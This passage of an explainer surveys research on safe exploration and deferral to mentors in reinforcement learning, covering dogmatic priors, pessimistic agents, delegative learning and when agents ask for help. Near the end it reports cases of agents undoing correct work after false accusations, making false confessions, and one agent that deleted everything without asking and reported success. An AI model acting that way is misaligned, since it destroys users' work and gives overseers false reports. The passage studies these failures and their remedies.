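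A Bayesian agent can decide that such possibilities are too unlikely to test. In another of their examples, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while a second gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent initially thinks there is a 50% chance that this step never comes. With γ = 0.9 and values scaled between 0 and 1, trying the second action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. After a failed try at step 100, the agent is 99% sure that the second action will never give a reward, and the expected value of another try is at most 0.46. It reasonably stops exploring, but if the change comes at step 150, it will never find out.

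### A prior that punishes every departure

A Bayesian agent can also refuse to explore from the beginning. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how to make AIXI follow almost any routine. Take a computable policy π, such as always pulling lever A, and let ξ be AIXI's usual average over hypotheses. Construct an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π but gives a reward of 0 forever once it departs from π. Then combine them, with a small ε:

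$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

As long as the agent follows π, ν and ξ make the same predictions, so no observation changes the odds between them. The agent always gives ν a weight of 1/(1 + ε). With rewards between 0 and 1, any departure from π is therefore worth at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} \;<\; \varepsilon$$

The agent keeps to its routine as long as it expects a value above ε from it. With ε = 0.1, it is 91% sure that any departure means ruin, so it will stay with a routine worth 0.11 even if another action would actually yield 1. Leike and Hutter call ξ′ a dogmatic prior. It still gives every hypothesis some weight, so AIXI's definition allows it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the result to classes of environments that don't contain the average ξ, by pairing each environment with a more heavily weighted version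 that punishes departures.

A designer is unlikely to choose this prior by accident, because it puts half its weight on a punishment tailored to one policy. But much weaker pessimism can have the same effect. If the agent believes lever C has more than a one-in-three chance of breaking the machine, it never pulls C and never learns whether it was right.

Leike and Hutter suggest adding exploration to AIXI. An agent that explores by Thompson sampling, for example, is asymptotically optimal in the weaker sense that only its average shortfall has to vanish. But Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove a similar theorem for such agents: either the agent is destroyed, or its destruction stops being regularly accessible. Adding exploration to overcome dogmatism therefore brings back the risk of destruction, unless the agent can learn about lever C from someone else.

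### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe a pessimistic agent that can hand any decision to a mentor. The mentor may be a person or a policy that the designer already trusts. The agent has one set of hypotheses about the world and another about how the mentor behaves. At each step it does the following:

1. It ranks its world models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total weight exceeds β, a number below 1 that the designer sets.
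2. It finds the lowest value that any kept model gives each policy, and selects the policy for which this lowest value is highest.
3. It draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to its current beliefs, and computes the value of letting that mentor act in that world.
4. It defers to the real mentor if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, or if its own worst-case value is 0. Otherwise it follows the policy it selected.

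Suppose the agent has three models of the levers, with values scaled so that a constant reward of 1 is worth 1.

| Model | Probability | Value of A | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| C is good | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| C is fairly good | 0.06 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| C breaks the machine | 0.04 | 0.6 | 0 |

With β = 0.95, the agent keeps the models in the top two rows, values C at 0.7 and pulls it. With β = 0.97, it keeps all three, values C at 0 and prefers A. An agent that averaged over the models would value C at 0.85. So β determines whether the agent considers the 4% risk at all, but if it does, it values C as if the bad outcome were certain.

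The cautious version can still learn that C is safe. Its worst-case value is 0.6. Suppose it draws the model in which C is good and a mentor who would pull C, which gives a value of 0.9. If the random amount is uniform between 0 and 2, the agent has a 15% chance of deferring. If the mentor then pulls C and it yields 0.9, that result rules out the other models, and the agent can pull C without help from then on.

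Cohen and Hutter assume that the true environment and the mentor's true policy are among the hypotheses, and that actual rewards stay above some positive minimum. They prove that the agent's value eventually becomes at least as high as the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring to the mentor tends to zero. The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0.5. In the long run, the agent chooses the better action more than half the time.

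### Events without a precedent

The safety theorem concerns any event E that has not happened yet, even if nobody has described E to the agent or recognized it. But the agent's hypotheses must include every model that a program can run within certain limits of time and memory, and a program must be able to check for E within similar limits.

The proof uses a twin of the true environment in which E leads to a reward of 0 forever. Until E happens, the twin predicts everything as well as the truth does, so the odds between them never change. If β is high enough for the agent to keep the twin, any policy that causes E at once has a worst-case value of 0. The agent chooses another policy, or defers if every policy has a worst-case value of 0. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time by its own choice is at most

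$$\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}$$

where w(μ_E) is the twin's initial weight. The twin works like Leike and Hutter's ν. Their agent stays stuck, whereas Cohen and Hutter's can wait for the mentor to take the new step.

The required pessimism can be extreme. Suppose a long period under the mentor's control has raised the true model's weight to one half, and the twin's program is 20 bits longer because it has to describe E. The twin's weight is then about one in two million, and a 99% guarantee requires 1 − β to be below 5 in a billion. An agent this pessimistic also keeps many other unlikely models, some of which may predict disaster from ordinary actions. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments from 2003 in which Gaskett found that planning for the worst possible outcome did more harm than good.

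The theorem also applies equally to good and bad events. An agent this cautious probably won't be the first to cause a fire or, if it counts as a new event, to find a better way of running the machine. Cohen and Hutter still expect a 99% pessimistic agent to outperform people, because people often miss patterns that their own observations support with 99% confidence. Their argument is informal, and they have no algorithm that could test it in a complex environment. The agent is computable in practice only if its set of models is very simple.

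Cohen, Catt and Hutter tested a simpler related agent called Mentee, which defers to a mentor when it expects to learn a lot from doing so and otherwise maximizes its average expected reward. They used a 10 × 10 grid where an agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred on about 7% of steps and earned more reward on average than both its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which kept exploring until they fell into traps. But Mentee's guarantee covers only its exploration, so a bad generalization can still lead it into a trap when it acts on its own predictions.

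### Reading safety from the advisor's choices

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a stronger performance guarantee in a smaller setting, with finitely many states, actions and hypotheses. Each hypothesis describes both the environment and an advisor. The advisor must never take an action that lowers the reward achievable in the long run, and in every state it must have more than some minimum chance of taking the best action.

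The agent draws a hypothesis at random and follows the best policy for it for a fixed number of steps. Before each action, it checks whether every hypothesis still under consideration gives the advisor some chance of taking that action. If any does not, the agent delegates to the advisor. It also discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold.

For the levers, suppose there are two equally likely hypotheses. In one, C is good and the advisor pulls it 10% of the time. In the other, C breaks the machine and the advisor never pulls it. Whenever the agent would otherwise pull C, it delegates to the advisor. If the advisor pulls C, that proves C is safe. If the advisor pulls A 44 times in a row, the probability that C is good falls below 1%. An agent with a 1% threshold then drops that hypothesis and settles on A, without ever seeing the machine break.

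Kosoy proves that the agent's loss per step, compared with the optimal policy, is at most proportional to (1 − γ)^(1/4), while the number of delegations grows roughly as (1 − γ)^(−1/4). Making the agent's horizon 16 times longer therefore halves the bound on the loss per step and only doubles the number of delegations. But the constants are large. With ten hypotheses, three actions and an advisor who takes the best action 10% of the time, the bound on the loss is uninformative until the horizon is at least about 30 million steps, even if we set the theorem's unspecified constant to 1.

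Real agents rarely meet exactly the same state twice. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) therefore lets an agent transfer what it has learned between similar states. A standard learning algorithm proposes an action, and the agent looks for the most similar earlier state in which it asked for help and the mentor took that action. If that state is too different from the current one, the agent asks again and does what the mentor does. It also occasionally asks at random to keep the learning algorithm accurate.

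They measure regret by running the agent and the mentor separately from the same starting point, so an agent that falls into a trap the mentor would have avoided keeps losing at every later step. Both the regret and the number of questions grow more slowly than the number of steps T. Up to constants and logarithms, the bound is

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Over a million steps, that comes to questions on about 3% of steps when n = 1, but on 53% when n = 10.

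The three approaches make different demands on the mentor.

| Approach | Setting | What the mentor must do | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Hutter | Any countable set of world models | Follow a policy the agent considers possible | At least the mentor's in the long run, at no known rate |
| Kosoy | Finitely many states, actions and hypotheses | Avoid traps and sometimes act optimally | Close to optimal, at a known rate |
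| Plaut and colleagues | Infinitely many states, with a measure of similarity | Follow a policy from a known class | Close to the mentor's, at a known rate |

### When the mentor makes mistakes

None of the three guarantees protects the agent from harm the mentor causes. Kosoy's condition is the easiest to violate, because the agent treats any action the advisor might take as safe. If the advisor is a surgeon who makes a fatal slip once in a thousand operations, a correct hypothesis about the surgeon gives the slip a positive probability, so the check no longer rules it out. The survival instinct of offline learners fails in a similar way when the data contain bad behaviour.

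Cohen and Hutter's theorem also has a gap, because it covers only the action that completes an event. In the coin example, Cohen and Hutter prove that for every β below 1, an observer is certain to eventually become 99% sure that the choices don't come from a fair coin. If the safety theorem applies to this event, a very pessimistic agent will usually let the mentor make the toss that convinces the observer, even though the agent's earlier choices made the difference. A mentor who sees only the last decision could complete a harmful sequence in the same way. Cohen and Hutter warn that mentors may avoid dangerous sequences of actions only because the sequences are complicated, and may not recognize one when they see it.

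People can also be wrong about what has already happened. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studies over-correction, in which agents based on language models damage correct work after someone falsely accuses them of a mistake. One remedy blocks irreversible actions until the agent cites checkable evidence or the user confirms a second time. In tests with two models, this cut over-correction from 42% to 12%. But a user who is sincerely mistaken can confirm twice. A stricter rule requires the agent to find new evidence in its workspace before undoing verified work, whatever the user says. This reduced over-correction about as much, to 13%, and resulted in fewer false confessions.

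### Knowing when to ask

An agent can benefit from a good mentor only if it recognizes when it needs one. The agent that Plaut and colleagues describe has to measure exactly how similar two states are, and they acknowledge that detecting unfamiliar situations reliably is a major open problem. A 3 mm spot on an X-ray looks much like a 3.1 mm spot, but if the risk of cancer rises sharply at 3 mm, the agent has to treat them as very different.

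Current agents often fail to notice what they don't know. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), models passed 75–89% of tasks when they had all the necessary information, but only 4–24% when some was missing and they had to decide whether to ask for it. Asking about everything isn't helpful either, because a person could do the work faster alone than by answering constant questions. The benchmark therefore scores both whether an agent asks when it should and whether its questions are needed. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on this score improved its questions and its success rate, and the gains carried over to other kinds of task. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) poses a harder version of the problem, in which the agent has no contact with the expert during training and must decide after deployment when to hand over control.

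A designer can also make the agent ask for help based on what an action could destroy, rather than how uncertain the agent is. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a system in which developers label each type of action in advance. Uploading a file is labeled as always irreversible, so the system asks the user first, while scrolling a page is labeled as never irreversible, so the system proceeds without asking. For actions that may be irreversible, such as clicking a button, a language model judges whether to ask. The lever calculation supports this approach, since advice was worth 500 times as much when a bad pull could break the machine. Labels also help when an agent is confident but wrong. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reports a case in which an agent's instructions changed from archiving selected items to a sweeping deletion. The agent deleted everything without asking and reported success. Labeling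 deletion as irreversible would have made the agent ask first, but labels don't help when developers wrongly believe a type of action is reversible.

### When waiting is also dangerous

Asking for help takes time, which the formal models mostly leave out. Cohen and Hutter's agent incurs no penalty for deferring, and the mentor always answers immediately. If the technician in the lever example took 300 days to reply and the agent couldn't pull any levers in the meantime, the answer would no longer be worth waiting for. A backup driver may have only a second or two to respond.

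The familiar action can also be dangerous. Suppose each pull of lever A has a 0.2% chance of breaking the machine for good after it pays out. Over 1,000 days, A is then worth about 260 instead of 600. If a good C causes no wear, the chance that C is good now has to be above only 29%, down from 67%, for the agent to try it. This holds even though a bad C would still break the machine for good. An agent that counts only the risks of new actions would stay with A and probably lose the machine anyway.

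A worst-case rule can account for the danger of inaction if the agent's models describe it. But if one of the models the agent keeps predicts ruin from acting and another predicts ruin from waiting, every option has a worst-case value of 0, and Cohen and Hutter's agent has to defer to its mentor. The pessimistic imitator that Cohen and colleagues propose also has to defer if it gives every action a probability of zero. Without a mentor, neither rule gives the agent a way to choose. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an agent without a mentor might learn from mistakes that are bad but not fatal, as people become more careful about food after food poisoning, but their theory doesn't yet cover this.
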